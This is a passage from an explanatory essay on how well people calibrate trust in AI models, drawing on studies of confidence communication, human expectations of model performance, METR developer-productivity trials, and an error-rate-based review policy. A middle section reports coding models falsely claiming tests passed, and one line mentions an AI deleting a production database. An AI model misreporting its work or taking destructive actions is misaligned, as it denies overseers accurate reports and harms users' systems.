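| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached readers. Readers were also overconfident overall on the multiple-choice questions. That overconfidence may be smaller in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

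In a second experiment, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. The models wrote these explanations after choosing their answers, so they weren't reasoning traces. A displayed trace may well have the same effect, though, because it is also long and looks like a justification. Whether the trace is faithful is a separate problem.

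When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, readers estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning of uncertainty is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the answer or pass the case to an expert.

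### Judging one task by another

People also have to predict how a model will do on tasks they haven't tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making such predictions. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't. When they did, their revisions were consistent enough for a small language model to predict fairly well.

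People's expectations don't match the way models fail. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation. This made study participants more confident that it could work out (−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7), but it didn't get the correct answer, −3. It also kept track of footballers who swapped positions in one puzzle, but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

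A more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The more capable one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If a user sees this model succeed at multivariable calculus and then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the model will get a third of them wrong. The weaker model will get everything right if the same user gives it only arithmetic.

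To estimate the effect for real models, Vafa and colleagues combined predicted human beliefs with answers from eight models, and penalised misplaced confidence more heavily as the stakes rose. GPT-4 scored best for a user who delegates anything with at least a 50% chance of success. For a user who demands 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the small model Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. That ranking is fragile because the gap is tiny and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low scores across all the models matter more than the ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and a score of 0.38 means that people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

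These models are old, and people now have much more experience with AI. But a model can still have one ability and lack another that usually goes with it in people. For example, Hong found that models with top benchmark scores fell short at Epoch AI's own work.

### The junior colleague whose tests are always green

Fowler thinks people have "decent reason" to compare a model to a junior colleague, but he thinks its false reports that tests have passed weaken the comparison. He suggests that HR would soon get involved if a junior engineer made such reports.

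Comparing a model to a new engineer rightly suggests that somebody should review its code, but a reviewer who takes the comparison literally will check the wrong things. A manager reads a new engineer's code closely but usually believes a report that the tests passed, since few people would risk their job by lying about something so easy to check. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which may write "all tests green" because coding tasks usually end that way.

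Thinking of the model as a colleague also suggests the wrong response to a false report. A manager who caught an engineer inventing test results would stop trusting that person with anything. A model's false report is a good reason to ignore its reports, but much weaker evidence that its code is bad. The harness can run the tests itself and show the developer the results, so nobody has to rely on the model's account. Fowler was writing in August 2025, and newer models may misreport results less often, but the check takes little effort and is still worth keeping.

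### Developers who felt faster

METR ran the best-known test of whether developers can judge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 real tasks the developers had listed. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

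The developers predicted before starting that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted savings of 38% to 39%.

This is a test of trust because developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed. With well-calibrated expectations, they would have used it only where it saved time, and should have been at least as fast on average as without it. They seem not to have noticed that it was slowing them down, even after weeks of work and with a record of their times.

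Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows developers down in general. The projects they studied were large and had strict standards, and the developers knew the code very well. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Developers can check a model's work most easily in code they know, but they may also need its help least there, so the habit that Stack Overflow's respondents report may save less time than it seems to.

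METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Allowing AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* corrects for these choices with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

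Developers' own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of their work, the median reported gain was only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

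METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of coding sessions instead of self-reports. It estimates that Claude Code made seven METR staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they gave it, but treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Experienced developers probably do save time with current tools, but they should measure how much, since their impressions are a poor guide.

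### What too little trust costs

Too much trust in a model causes incidents that people investigate, such as Replit's deleted database, but nobody keeps a log of work that a model could have done. Too little trust is therefore harder to notice, and it may also last longer. Vafa and colleagues predict that people revise their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones. A developer who gives up on a model after an early failure won't see its later successes, so nothing corrects the first impression. The JetBrains interviews suggest that people who think of AI as a tool are the most likely to give up.

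One developer in METR's second trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If this estimate is even roughly right, someone who refuses to use AI for such a task loses about two working days. The refusal would be a mistake even if the model were a pattern matcher, because nobody can tell from that description how often its patterns lead to the right result.

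Old impressions also become wrong as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An engineer whose idea of AI comes from the older model may be doing work by hand that the newer one could do.

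### A review policy based on measured errors

Checking everything has become harder as models produce more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Review became the bottleneck, so some of the gains in coding did not reach the finished software. A team with limited time for review therefore needs to spend it where mistakes are likely or harmful.

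Suppose the shop's model does four jobs, and an employee can check one result for $1 and catch any mistake. As with automatic checks, checking every case saves money only if the error rate is above a break-even point, here $1 divided by the cost of a mistake. The shop first checks 300 random cases of each job. Because those cases may contain unusually few mistakes by chance, the shop compares the break-even point with the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the data (a one-sided 95% confidence limit).

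| Job | Cases a month | Cost of a mistake | Break-even error rate | Mistakes in 300 cases | Upper limit | Cases to check each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort emails by topic | 10,000 | $5 | 20% | 12 | 6.4% | 50 |
| Spot refund requests | 4,000 | $20 | 5% | 6 | 3.9% | 400 |
| Approve refunds | 1,000 | $50 | 2% | 3 | 2.6% | All |
| Judge whether a fault is dangerous | 500 | $2,000 | 0.05% | 3 | 2.6% | All |

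The shop checks every refund approval and every fault judgment, but for different reasons, although both have a measured error rate of 1%. A missed danger costs so much that checking every fault judgment will be worthwhile for the foreseeable future. For refunds, 1% is below the break-even point, and the shop checks every case only because the true error rate could be higher. If the next 300 refund cases also contain three mistakes, the upper limit on the estimated error rate will fall just below 2%, and the shop can switch to checking a sample.

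For the other two jobs, the monthly sample must be large enough to reveal a serious rise in errors. The shop goes back to checking everything if it finds more than five mistakes in the 50 sorted emails, or more than 12 in the 400 possible refund requests. If the true error rate reached the break-even point, the shop would catch it in at least 95% of months. If the rate for refund requests stayed at 2%, the shop would raise a false alarm in about 6% of months.

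At the measured error rates in this example, a manager who doesn't trust the model at all and checks every case of all four jobs would spend $15,500 a month. One who trusts it completely and checks nothing would lose about $14,100 a month to mistakes. The policy costs about $5,400 a month, made up of $1,950 for checking and roughly $3,400 for mistakes that get through.

The accuracy of the figures depends on the checking. Employees who approve hundreds of correct results in a row may stop reading them properly, so the shop should test them with planted errors, as it does with its automatic checks. It should draw the sample at random, because employees who choose what to check will probably pick cases that look odd and miss confidently worded mistakes that look ordinary. Each time the model changes, the shop has to check another 300 cases of each job.
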